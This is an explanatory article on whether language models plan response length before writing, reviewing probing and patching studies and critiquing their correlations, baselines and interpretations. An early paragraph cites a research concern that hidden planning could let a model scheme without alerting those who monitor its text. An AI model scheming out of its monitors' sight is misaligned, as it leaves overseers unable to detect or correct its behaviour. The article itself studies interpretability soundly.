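# Whether language models plan response length before they start generating

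## What would it mean for a language model to plan the length of its answer?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes which token is likely to come next, and the answer ends when the next token is a special end marker. This procedure doesn't require the model to decide in advance how long the answer will be. Even so, a simple statistical predictor can estimate the answer's length in tokens with moderate accuracy from the numbers the model has computed by the end of the question. Some researchers consider this foresight to be planning, while others reserve the word for cases where the model demonstrably uses such an estimate.

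Engineers who run chatbots want estimates of response length because a short request stuck behind a long one keeps its user waiting. Researchers who study the insides of models want to know how much a model determines internally before it shows in the output. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) raise the safety concern that unspoken planning could let a model scheme without alerting whoever monitors its text.

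The question is simplest for ordinary models, which answer without a separate thinking phase. These can be base models, trained only to continue text, or instruction-tuned models, trained further to answer requests.

### How a response starts and stops

The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token and appends it to the sequence, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer sequence. In greedy decoding, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses in its worked example, the software always picks the most probable token. In sampling, it picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.2 is picked one time in five on average.

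One entry in the vocabulary is the end-of-sequence token, whose emission ends the response. It competes with the other tokens at every step, and its probability has a precise meaning, which *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) derives: it is the chance that a text which begins in this way ends at exactly this point. So there is a stopping probability at each step, and the length of a response is just the number of the step at which the end-of-sequence token first comes up. (Operators also set a maximum length. A response that runs into the maximum has no natural length, and Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, leave such cases out of their measurements.)

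A model gives the same response to a prompt every time under greedy decoding, but under sampling the length can vary. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had two mid-sized models answer each prompt 16 times. For six prompts they show as examples, the longest response was two to four times as long as the median. This variation, called the within-prompt spread, limits how accurately any method can predict length from the prompt alone.

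### Where a plan could sit

Between the incoming tokens and the outgoing probabilities lies a stack of layers, 26 of them in the small model Gemma-2-2B. Each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer's update as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

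where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it arrives from the layer below and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention step has made its addition. Attention is the part that moves information between positions: it lets one token's vector take in material from the vectors of others. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, works on each position separately. The vector at one position in one layer is a hidden state.

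The hidden state at the last token of the prompt, called the prompt-end state, is the natural place to look for a length chosen before the model starts to write, because the model generates the first token of the response from it. Each layer has its own prompt-end state. In a chat model, the last token of the prompt is usually part of the template around the user's message rather than the user's last word.

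Information about length could also sit earlier in the prompt. Attention in these models runs only backwards, but every position in the response can draw on every token of the prompt. A model asked for one sentence could therefore use the words "one sentence" directly at each step, without carrying a summary of them through the prompt-end state. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found something similar with rhyme. They gave models the first line of a couplet and found that the hidden state at the line break already contained information about the rhyme to come. Yet when they replaced the activations at the line break, the output of every model but one hardly changed, because those models continued to draw on the rhyme word in the first line. Likewise, if changing the prompt-end state doesn't change the length of a response, the relevant information could still be earlier in the prompt.

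### Predictable, decodable, used

To say that a model "knows" how long its answer will be can mean three things, and they call for different evidence.

The weakest claim is that length is predictable from the prompt, which one can test without examining the model's internals. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) does so with a separate 86-million-parameter text encoder that receives only the text of the request. The encoder predicts the centre and width of the distribution of response lengths, and accounts for 82% of the variance in the centre and 76% in the width. Requests for essays tend to get longer replies than requests for the name of a capital city, and a separate predictor can learn this pattern. Under greedy decoding, predictability in principle is close to trivial, because the prompt fixes the entire response and one can find its length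 by running the model.

A stronger claim is that a length estimate is decodable from the model's hidden states. The tool for testing it is a probe, a small predictor that researchers train on the hidden states of a frozen model, meaning one whose own parameters they leave alone. They run the model on several thousand prompts, save the prompt-end state each time, let the model write its answer and count the tokens. Then they fit the probe to these pairs and try it on prompts that it has not seen. Merzouk and colleagues use the simplest kind, a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

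$$\hat{T} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are the fitted parameters, and $\hat{T}$ is the estimated length. The probe is deliberately simple because a powerful one might compute the length itself from scattered clues in the hidden state, and its success would then reflect the probe's computation more than the model's.

The third claim is that the model uses the estimate to determine when to stop. Only this claim describes a length plan, which is a length estimate that exists before the response and helps determine when it ends. Even a perfectly accurate probe cannot establish this claim, because a probe only reads the hidden state and does not affect what the model writes.

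A probe can detect information that a model makes little use of, as work on a different property, truth, shows. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe that reads truth and falsehood from the last prompt token of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, and split what it reads into separate features. Removing features on which both the probe and the model's output depended flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's True/False answers. Removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, compared with 1% for features chosen at random. A model can also use information that probes barely detect. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that replacing some positions in the middle layers changed the model's count, although probes could recover little about the count from those positions. A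 probe's failure to find a planned length therefore doesn't prove that the model has no plan.

Evidence that a model uses the information a probe finds has to come from intervention. In activation patching, researchers replace activations in one run with those from another and check whether the output changes. In steering, they add a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model writes. Hanna and Ameisen tried patching on a story task in which the model had to introduce an animal. Probes on the last prompt token could often predict which animal would appear. The researchers then replaced that token's activations, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The second prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, and the original animal mostly stayed. Either the models did not use the information the probes found, or they could recover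 the choice from the rest of the prompt, which the swap had left intact. Neither explanation supports the idea that the last prompt token held the decision.

The field's terminology does not follow these distinctions. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use "response planning" whenever a probe on the prompt's hidden states predicts a property of the response better than a trivial baseline. *ParaScopes* (2025) defines planning as decodability before generation, and *LARFT* (2026) describes length information at the first generated token as a "planning capability". Merzouk and colleagues report the same type of probe results but avoid the word because they have not shown that the model uses the estimate that the probe decodes.

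Their caution seems right, for a reason Hanna and Ameisen give. If a model can only write 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its tokens far into the future, even though the model has nothing to plan. Under Hanna and Ameisen's definition, a model plans only if an internal representation of a future word causes it to write that word and also to write a lead-up into which the word fits. A length plan as defined above has to meet only the counterpart of the first condition, so a model that picked a length and then stopped there mid-thought would still have a length plan, though a bad one.

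### A model that stops at random

The length of an answer can be somewhat predictable even if the model has no plan. Suppose a model answers questions on two topics, and half of all prompts concern each. Every token it writes has a 1 in 100 chance of being the last on the first topic and a 1 in 200 chance on the second, however long the answer already is. Answers then average 100 tokens on the first topic and 200 on the second.

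The usual score for a length predictor is mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the actual length. Wang and colleagues give a short proof that the median is the guess that minimises this error. Raising a guess from $a$ to $a+1$ tokens changes the expected error by $2P(L \le a) - 1$, where $L$ is the actual length. This lowers the error if fewer than half of the responses have length $a$ or less, and raises it if more than half do.

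A predictor that cannot see the topic must give the same answer for every prompt, and its best choice is the median of the whole collection. This is the constant-median baseline, the standard yardstick for length probes. If one treats length as continuous, so that it follows an exponential distribution on each topic, the overall median $m$ satisfies

$$\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-m/100} + \tfrac{1}{2}e^{-m/200} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

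which gives about 96 tokens. A predictor with access to the topic can use the topic's own median, which is the mean times $\ln 2$.

| Predictor | Guess | Error, short topic | Error, long topic | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see the topic | 96 | 73 | 143 | 108 |
| Can see the topic | 69 or 139 | 69 | 139 | 104 |

Using the topic to predict length lowers the error from about 108 tokens to about 104. The gain is small because most of the error comes from chance in when the model stops, but it would be clear with enough prompts. Yet the model has no representation of length, and its stopping rule doesn't depend on how much it has written or on a planned length. An answer on the short topic that has already reached 300 tokens has, on average, another 100 to go, the same as at the start.

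A probe on this model's prompt-end state would also succeed at predicting length. The hidden state has to reflect the topic for the model to answer the question, and the probe itself could convert the topic with longer answers into a prediction of 139 tokens. Patching in the hidden states from a prompt on the other topic could also double or halve the average answer length even without a length plan, because the topic governs the stopping probability. Showing that the model has a length plan would require changing the supposed length estimate while keeping the subject matter fixed.

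A stopping probability of 1 in 200 that applies equally at every step sets no endpoint for any particular answer. A model that relied on an endpoint would have to become more likely to stop as it approached that point. The distinction is less sharp than the definitions suggest, however, because a constant probability of 1 in 200 gives an average length of 200 steps, and one could argue that it is simply that length written as a fraction.

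Real models are more complicated. The scheduling study collected 100 responses to each of 1,000 real chatbot prompts, and an exponential distribution fitted acceptably for only 10.7% of the prompts. The log-t distribution, which has a much heavier tail, fitted 93.1%. The paper still explains the tail by stopping rates rather than planned lengths. Some responses reach stretches where stopping is very unlikely, such as when the model has opened a brace in structured data and not yet closed it, and the paper proves that a suitable mixture of high and low stopping rates produces a heavy tail. The invented model also overstates how much length varies by chance. On each of its topics, the average error of the best guess is as large as the guess. Wang and colleagues, using mathematics, coding, long-text and chat prompts, found that a response's length typically differed from the median for its prompt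 by only 11% to 18%.

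## Can the length of an answer be read before the first word is written?

The length of an answer can be predicted moderately well before the first word is written, at least for instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters. In the most direct test, Dong and colleagues trained probes to predict answer length from the hidden states of eight models, then compared the predictions with the lengths of the answers the models wrote. For the tuned models, the correlation was between 0.80 and 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. It was much lower for base models, and it fell for every model when the test prompts came from a different collection than the training prompts.

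The researchers ran the same test on the number of reasoning steps in solutions to maths problems. They also probed for an answer's content (such as which animal would appear in a story) and its quality (such as whether the answer to a medical question would be correct). The probes did better than random guessing on both.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers studied response length with prompts from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. One prompt asks why the oceans are important to the global ecosystem. They studied reasoning steps with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They stored each layer's state at the end of the prompt, let the model respond under greedy decoding, and trained a probe to predict the number of tokens or steps from those states.

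Their probe is slightly more powerful than a linear one. It is a small neural network with one hidden layer:

$$\hat{g} = v \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(W h + b) + c$$

Here $h$ is the prompt-end state in one layer and $\hat{g}$ is the predicted count. Each row of $W$ produces one weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, called a hidden unit. The ReLU function replaces negative values with zero, and $v$ and $c$ combine the units into a single prediction. Training minimised the squared error, so uncertain predictions tend towards the mean length rather than the median.

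The researchers split the data 60:20:20 into parts for training, validation and testing. For each model they tried every layer and eleven probe sizes, from 1 to 1,024 hidden units, which makes 352 combinations for a model with 32 layers. The score they report is the test result of the best combination, averaged over three random seeds. (Presumably the validation part decided which combination was best. If the test part had decided, the scores would be somewhat too high.)

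The tuned models were Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat. The researchers compared each with its base model, although the Mistral pair is not an exact match because the tuned model is version 0.2 and the base model is version 0.1. For the length task, the tuned models received only the question, in their usual chat template. The base models first saw two example questions with answers, each followed by a written end-of-response marker, and the researchers cut a base model's output where it wrote that marker. A base model's response length is therefore measured up to a marker it learned from the prompt, whereas a tuned model learned during training when to emit the end-of-sequence token.

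Responses that were incomplete, longer than 1,000 tokens or shorter than 8 did not count, and neither did solutions with more than 8 steps.

According to the appendix, Dong and colleagues got more data by also cutting responses at random points, running the model on the prompt plus the truncated response, and pairing the hidden state at the cut with a new label. For maths problems, this label was the number of steps remaining. For length, it was presumably the number of tokens remaining, though they do not say so. They kept each response and its truncated versions in the same part of the split, so the probe was never tested on a version of a response it had trained on. But they give no separate scores for hidden states at the end of the prompt. This complicates the headline claim because, if the test set included truncated responses, the correlations partly measure how well a probe predicts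 how much of a partly written answer is left.

### Results for length

The researchers report three correlation coefficients. Pearson's measures how closely the predicted and actual lengths follow a straight line. Spearman's does the same for their ranks, so it measures only how well the probe orders the responses by length. Kendall's compares how many of all possible pairs of responses the probe orders correctly with how many it orders incorrectly.

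They also tested whether a probe trained on UltraChat worked on prompts from another collection, which they call AlpacaEval. (Their link leads to the Alpaca instruction set, not to the benchmark usually known as AlpacaEval.) Each table cell gives Spearman's coefficient, then Pearson's.

| Model pair | Tuned, UltraChat | Base, UltraChat | Tuned, AlpacaEval | Base, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
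| Mistral-7B | 0.83 / 0.81 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.56 / 0.50 | 0.34 / 0.35 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.57 / 0.51 | 0.64 / 0.57 | 0.30 / 0.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.23 / 0.22 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.41 / 0.36 | 0.59 / 0.58 | 0.35 / 0.32 |

For the tuned models on UltraChat, Kendall's coefficient was between 0.59 and 0.66, which means the probe correctly identifies the longer of two randomly chosen responses about 80% to 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On AlpacaEval, the figure is between 66% and 73%. For base models, it is 65% to 73% on UltraChat and 58% to 62% on AlpacaEval.

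Pearson's coefficient gives an idea of how much a probe could reduce the error in tokens. If $\sigma_L$ is the standard deviation of the lengths, $\sigma_e$ the standard deviation of the errors that remain after the best straight-line correction of the predictions, and $r$ the correlation, then

$$\sigma_e = \sigma_L \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

Given the tuned models' correlations, the probes' error on UltraChat is 41% to 47% smaller than that of a predictor that always guesses the mean. On AlpacaEval it is only 12% to 19% smaller. Dong and colleagues describe the AlpacaEval correlations as strong and conclude that the probes capture general patterns rather than features of one dataset. The correlations are clearly above zero, so some of what the probes learned carries over to AlpacaEval, but most of the reduction in error is lost.

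It's hard to say why. The probes may have learned patterns specific to UltraChat, or length may be harder to predict for Alpaca's instructions. A probe trained and tested on AlpacaEval would have helped separate the two explanations, but the researchers report no such score. The transfer is also weak evidence of what the probe detects, because requests for essays tend to get long answers in both collections, and a probe that only recognised essay requests would transfer too.

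The gap between tuned and base models is large in every pair. Dong and colleagues suggest that models need fine-tuning to develop a good representation of structure, whereas pretraining is enough for content. This may be true of length, but the tuned and base models also had different prompts and different ways of stopping, which could account for some of the gap.

The tuned models' responses also seem to have covered a wider range of lengths than the base models' responses. In the paper's plots for UltraChat, the axes run to 800 or 1,000 tokens for tuned models and only to 400 or 500 for base models. A narrower range lowers the correlation even if the probe is equally accurate in tokens. Suppose the probe's errors have a standard deviation of 80 tokens for both kinds of model. The formula above then gives a correlation of 0.85 if the lengths have a standard deviation of 150 tokens, but 0.60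 if they have one of 100. These numbers are invented, and the paper does not report the real standard deviations. But a difference in range could account for a good part of a gap like the one between tuned and base models, even if their hidden states represent length equally well.

### Results for reasoning steps

For the maths problems, the gap between tuned and base models mostly disappears. The columns for the second dataset show how probes trained on GSM8K performed on what the researchers call MATH, though their link leads to DeepMind's mathematics dataset, not the competition problems usually given that name. Each cell again gives Spearman's coefficient, then Pearson's.

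| Model pair | Tuned, GSM8K | Base, GSM8K | Tuned, MATH | Base, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.47 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.59 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.82 / 0.79 | 0.84 / 0.71 | 0.66 / 0.55 | 0.66 / 0.55 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.63 / 0.66 | 0.47 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.80 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.53 / 0.27 | 0.57 / 0.53 |

Dong and colleagues' results for steps don't support their claim that tuned models show stronger correlations than base models across datasets, for steps as well as for length. On MATH, the base model matches or beats the tuned one in all four pairs, by either coefficient. On GSM8K, the tuned Llama models do better by Spearman's coefficient, while the base and tuned models are close for Qwen and Mistral. So only the length results support the suggestion that structure in general needs fine-tuning.

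The Spearman and Pearson coefficients differ widely in some cells of the table. For Llama-2-7B-Chat on MATH, Spearman's is 0.47 and Pearson's is 0.12. A handful of extreme predictions could cause this, since they can greatly weaken a linear correlation while hardly changing the ranks. The Pearson score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K has a margin of 0.16, far larger than any other in the table, so its exact value is unreliable.

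The quantity the probe predicts is also somewhat artificial. The researchers prompt the model to solve the problem step by step, starting with "Step 1:", and count these markers. The model is following an instruction when it divides its answer into numbered steps, so the probe only has to predict how many there will be, a whole number no greater than 8. This may be why base models do so well. The prompt fixes the format for both kinds of model, so most of the remaining variation probably comes from the problem itself.

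In one GSM8K problem, Randy has 60 mango trees and 5 fewer than half as many coconut trees, and the task is to find how many trees he has in all. Solving it takes three operations: halve 60, subtract 5, and add the result to 60. A model that had worked out these steps before writing would have done a significant part of the planning. But a probe could also estimate the number of steps fairly well from the problem's length or the number of quantities it mentions, so the correlations are compatible with either explanation.

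### Layers, probe size and model size

Dong and colleagues repeated the probing at each layer. Length and number of steps were hard to read in the early layers, easiest in the middle layers, and somewhat harder in the last ones. The content of the answer tended to be easiest to read in later layers, while its correctness was about equally easy to read in all but the first few.

The researchers infer from this gradual build-up that the predictions reflect learned computation rather than simple statistical correlations. This seems too strong. In a chat template, the last token of the prompt is normally the same for every question, and in the base models' length prompt it is part of the "A:" that introduces the answer. With these prompts, the vector at this position is identical for all questions before the first layer and can differ only after attention has brought in information from the question.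 (The base models' prompt for maths problems ends with the problem, but its last token, such as a question mark, carries little information about the rest.) Any information about the whole question, such as its topic, therefore has to build up over the layers, whether or not it concerns length. To learn whether the middle-layer peak is specific to length, one would have to compare it with the layer profile of a probe for question type.

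For length and steps, the probes' scores stopped improving at around 16 hidden units, and larger probes sometimes did worse because they overfitted the training data. Dong and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the information is easy to access, but a 16-unit probe is less restrictive than it sounds. The hidden states of Llama-2-7B have 4,096 numbers, so such a probe has about 65,500 weights to fit, compared with about 4,100 for a linear probe. The type of question might also be just as easy to access as the length.

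The researchers also tested ten tuned models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families. Within each family, the larger models had higher correlations on UltraChat. This pattern did not hold across families, which suggests that architecture or training matters as well as size. The researchers left out base models because the small ones could not fit enough examples into their context and the large ones did not follow the same prompts reliably.

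Dong and colleagues describe this as planning ability that grows with model size. The evidence is thin, since Llama-3 and Qwen2 each have only two models in the study and so allow only one comparison each. The result could also have other explanations. Each probe predicts the length of its own model's responses, and larger models may write responses whose length is easier to predict from the question. Larger models also have larger hidden states (8,192 numbers in Llama-2-70B), which give the probe more inputs to predict from.

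### What a high correlation leaves open

A correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors in tokens. A probe that always predicted half the true length would get a perfect score on all three coefficients. A server that processes short requests first needs only the right order by length, which Kendall's and Spearman's coefficients measure. But a server that has to reserve memory for a response needs the number of tokens, as does anyone who wants to know how precise the model's supposed plan is.

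A probe can also get a high correlation by detecting only the type of question. Suppose half the prompts ask for a short fact and get answers averaging 50 tokens, with a standard deviation of 20, while the other half ask for an essay and get answers averaging 400 tokens, with a standard deviation of 100. A probe that only tells the two types apart, and predicts 50 or 400 tokens, would have a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the actual length. This is higher than any correlation in the tables, but the probe could not predict which of two essays would be longer.

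Real prompts do not fall into two such neat groups, so the example doesn't show that Dong and colleagues' probes work this way. That could be tested by comparing the probe with a predictor given only the prompt's text. The published version of their paper, which they presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025, has no such baseline for length or steps. They report the score of random guessing for tasks with a fixed set of answers, but for length and steps the only implicit comparison is a correlation of zero. Their last revision, posted in August 2025, has the same file size as the June version, so it is unlikely to include a new experiment.

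Another problem is that greedy decoding gives each prompt a single length, so the experiment can't show how much length varies between responses to the same prompt. A probe with a correlation of 0.85 might be reading a single intended length from the hidden state, with some noise, or the average of a wide range of lengths that are all still possible. One response per prompt isn't enough to distinguish the two. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that greedy decoding may not capture sampling well. They propose averaging the length over, say, ten sampled responses, or training probes to predict a whole distribution, but leave both for future work.

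### Why Dong and colleagues call this planning

Dong and colleagues recognise that their broad criterion for response planning, a probe that makes non-trivial predictions, could let in trivial cases. They give the example of a model that has to answer yes or no in the language of the question, which is either English or French. A probe could predict whether the answer will come from "yes" and "no" or from "oui" and "non" just by detecting the language, which would not show that the model had anticipated any specific content.

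They therefore also require the hidden state to encode a long-term property of the response that one could not infer from the next token. They designed some of their prompts to meet this condition. In the multiple-choice task, for instance, the model has to explain its reasoning before it names an option, so the first word of the response doesn't reveal the option.

The length task has no comparable safeguard. The tuned models received the UltraChat questions, and the first token of a response can hint at its length. For example, an answer that opens with a heading is likely to be longer than one that opens with "Yes". If the probe mainly detects which token comes next, the length result would fail the researchers' own condition. They could have checked this by predicting length from the first token alone, but they report no such test. Length is therefore among the properties they studied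 with the weakest support for the word "planning", even by their definition.

The researchers also asked models to state the length of their answers in advance, and the stated lengths were far less accurate than the probes' predictions. They conclude that models encode more about their plans than they can express. This conclusion again assumes that the probes detect a plan.

The information is a length plan in the stricter sense only if it influences when the response ends, and Dong and colleagues do not claim to have shown this. They leave open whether these representations directly influence the tokens that the model writes, and suggest intervention experiments to find out. In their review of earlier work, they also note that hidden states encode more information than models actively use. They are much less cautious in their summary for lay readers on the conference website, where they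 write that "these AIs actually create secret blueprints before they start writing". None of their experiments tested whether the models follow such a blueprint.

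## How accurate is the early prediction, and does it change as the model writes?

A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's hidden state at the end of the prompt predicts the length of its answers to school-level maths problems with an average error of 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length. Merzouk and colleagues, who ran this test, also found that random sampling accounts for much of the remaining error. The prediction changes as the model writes. In most of their comparisons, making a new prediction from the hidden state at every token works better than counting down from the initial estimate.

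### Errors in tokens

Merzouk and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, all instruction-tuned, on five sets of natural-language questions and two counting tasks. Among the question sets, GSM8K contains school-level maths problems and MATH contains competition-level ones. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions that the model answers with written reasoning, OpenThoughts-1k has questions that require long chains of reasoning, and TriviaQA has questions with short factual answers.

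The models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the most likely tokens even more likely to be chosen. The software also limited each choice to at most the 20 most probable tokens and cut off any answer that reached 1,024 tokens.

Unlike Dong and colleagues, they trained one probe on prompt-end states alone, so partly written answers cannot affect its score. The probe is linear and takes in the prompt-end states of all layers, which gives it more than 130,000 weights for Llama-3.1-8B. The official GSM8K training set has only 7,473 problems. With so many more weights than examples, a probe can easily fit chance patterns in the training data, so its error on new problems may make the hidden states look less informative than they are. The probe is also at a slight disadvantage because its training minimises squared error, while the score is mean absolute error.

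Each cell in the table gives the probe's error at the end of the prompt, then that of the constant-median baseline, in tokens.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 42.3 / 58.7 | 80.5 / 116.2 | 74.9 / 84.8 |
| MATH | 115.3 / 166.3 | 132.1 / 194.1 | 132.3 / 174.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 117.2 / 204.2 | 134.9 / 204.8 | 131.5 / 196.2 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 141.7 / 212.2 | 199.1 / 272.6 | 165.4 / 195.8 |
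| TriviaQA | 44.2 / 57.9 | 110.8 / 160.6 | not run |
| Counting up | 29.7 / 150.2 | 31.2 / 147.7 | 135.1 / 263.2 |
| Counting down | 5.3 / 150.2 | 8.4 / 150.6 | 35.9 / 265.1 |

The probe, which reads the prompt-end state, beats the baseline in all 20 cells. On the natural-language sets, its error is 12% to 43% lower than the baseline's. Its estimates are still coarse, with an error above 100 tokens for at least one model on four of the five sets.

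Response length seems easier to predict from the last prompt token than from the prompt as a whole. Wang and colleagues compared a probe on the last token's final-layer state with one on the average of that layer's states over all prompt tokens. Across four kinds of task, the last-token probe had an average error of 64 tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B and 49 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 76 and 58 for the other probe. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026) instead weights the model's hidden states by entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and concludes that they already contain "sufficient signals for length determination". When Wang and colleagues tried this method on Qwen's chat prompts, its error was 276 tokens, worse than the constant-median baseline's 265. They found that it tended to select a few early prompt tokens, whose hidden states can't contain anything about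 the rest of the request because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens.

### Why the counting tasks are easier

In the counting tasks, the model must count from 0 to a number $n$ given in the prompt, or from $n$ down to 0, and output only the numbers. The prompt therefore fixes the length of a correct answer, and the probe only has to recover $n$ and convert it to a token count. The largest $n$ is 300. For Llama, the baseline's error of 150 tokens is what we would expect if lengths were spread evenly between 0 and 600 tokens, or about two tokens per number.

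Llama's error, however, is almost six times as large for counting up as for counting down, although the answers contain the same numbers. This is probably because a model that counts down from 240 has to begin with "240", so its prompt-end state must contain $n$ to produce the next token, whereas a model that counts up always begins with "0". The very small error for counting down is therefore weak evidence that the model plans ahead, and the task would fail Dong and colleagues' requirement that one could not infer the property from the next token.

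Mistral's results fit this explanation. Its tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, so the first token of a countdown contains only the first digit of $n$, and the error is 36 tokens rather than 5.

Counting up is the more interesting case because Llama doesn't need $n$ to write the first token. The probe still predicts the length to within 30 tokens, or about 15 numbers, so the state at the end of the prompt already contains some information about the endpoint. That information may be only the number in the prompt rather than a length the model has worked out. This test is also easier than those on the other datasets because the probe is trained and evaluated on the same prompts, which cover 301 values of $n$.

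### How much of the error comes from sampling?

A model's answers to the same prompt vary in length, which limits the accuracy of any probe that uses only the prompt-end state. To measure this variation, Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten new answers from Llama-3.1-8B for each of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set. They compared the length of each answer with the median of the other nine, and the average difference was 34.8 tokens.

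This figure slightly overestimates the within-prompt spread, because the median of nine answers is only a rough estimate of the problem's typical length. Comparing each answer with the median of all ten gives an average difference of 30.0 tokens, which is an underestimate because each answer pulls the median towards itself.

A probe that knew the typical length for every problem would therefore still have an error of up to about 35 tokens. The gap that any probe could close is the distance from the baseline down to this limit, and the real probe closes

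$$\frac{58.7 - 42.3}{58.7 - 34.8} \approx 0.69$$

or about 69% of it. With the lower estimate of the spread, the share is 57%.

Both percentages make the probe look more precise than it is. Near the median, a wrong guess costs little: it moves further from about half of the possible answers and closer to the other half. A probe can therefore be well off the typical length and lose only a few tokens of average error. If the errors are roughly normal and independent, their squares add up, and one can subtract the part that comes from sampling:

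$$\sqrt{42.3^2 - 34.8^2} \approx 24 \qquad \sqrt{58.7^2 - 34.8^2} \approx 47$$

On this approximation, the probe misses a problem's typical length by about 24 tokens and the baseline by about 47, so the probe cuts the error it could in principle remove by about half.

Wang and colleagues measured nearly the same quantity directly, by scoring predictions against the median of 16 answers per prompt. On GSM8K, their best probe had an error of 19.6 tokens for Llama-3-8B, compared with 32.1 for the baseline. For Qwen-2.5-7B the figures were 30.4 and 59.6. The probe's error was thus 61% and 51% of the baseline's, close to the approximate result for Merzouk and colleagues' probe. (Theirs is a small neural network, and it learns from all 16 answers to each training prompt, so the two experiments are not identical.)

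Some of the remaining error comes from training probes on one sampled answer per prompt, because a single answer's length is a noisy measure of the typical length. When Wang and colleagues trained another of their probes on single answers instead of the median of 16, its error rose by between 2% and 18% in seven of eight combinations of model and task. Merzouk and colleagues' probe also learns from individual answers, so it probably has a similar problem.

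Sampling explains less of the probe's error on open-ended chat. Wang and colleagues' best probe was off by 93 tokens for Llama and 114 for Qwen, about twice the within-prompt spread. The probe must be missing the typical length itself, because they scored it against medians, which removes most of the sampling noise. They instead attribute the error to the high uncertainty of length in open conversation. The probe's error was still less than half the baseline's, which was 213 tokens for Llama and 265 for Qwen.

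### A narrow spread doesn't require a plan

Llama's answers on the GSM8K test set average about 227 tokens, so a within-prompt spread of 35 tokens is small. If Llama had a fixed probability of stopping at every token, like the invented model in the first section, the spread for the same average length would be $227 \times \ln 2 \approx 157$ tokens. That is more than four times what Merzouk and colleagues found, so Llama clearly does not stop this way on maths problems.

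Orderly content would be enough to explain the difference. Suppose a problem takes eight sentences to solve, and the model ends its answer once it has stated the result. Sentences average 28 tokens, with a standard deviation of 15, and their lengths are independent. The whole answer then averages 224 tokens, with a standard deviation of $15\sqrt{8} \approx 42$, which corresponds to a spread of about 34. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce the observed average and spread almost exactly without the model having any estimate of length. It only has to determine which calculation comes next and whether it has already stated the result.

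A probe could also use this model's state at the end of the prompt to predict the length of its answers, if that state reflects how complicated the problem is.

The two explanations differ in whether long early sentences should lead to shorter later ones. They should if the model aims at a total length, but they would not in the invented example. One could test this by checking whether the total length varies less over repeated answers than it would if sentence lengths varied independently. The test would work best on problems with only one sensible solution, because a choice between a short and a long method would hide the effect.

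### Is the length settled at the start?

All ten answers to a problem start from the same state at the end of the prompt but differ in length, so that state can't fix the exact length. It could fix an approximate length, which the model approaches with some error, or the length could keep changing as the model writes.

Merzouk and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how many tokens remain. One takes the probe's estimate at the end of the prompt, $\hat{T}_0$, and subtracts one for every token the model writes:

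$$\hat{r}_t = \max(\hat{T}_0 - t,\ 0)$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens written so far. This fixed estimate takes no account of what the model writes. If it says 260 tokens and the answer ends after 200, it is wrong by 60 tokens the whole way through. The alternative is a second linear probe, which predicts the remaining length from the current hidden states at every token. This per-token probe has no direct access to $t$ and has to infer progress from the hidden states.

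The table gives the average error of the fixed estimate first and the per-token probe second. Both averages weight every token equally, so long answers count more than short ones.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B | Olmo-3-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 44.0 / 36.6 | 94.5 / 76.7 | 82.9 / 66.9 |
| MATH | 123.3 / 109.9 | 131.9 / 123.1 | 132.2 / 122.2 |
| MMLU-Pro | 123.3 / 123.6 | 127.2 / 133.5 | 141.1 / 138.6 |
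| OpenThoughts-1k | 129.1 / 131.5 | 191.8 / 196.0 | 158.2 / 133.6 |
| TriviaQA | 60.9 / 50.1 | 140.9 / 116.8 | not run |
| Counting up | 29.8 / 34.4 | 31.6 / 33.4 | 137.8 / 69.5 |
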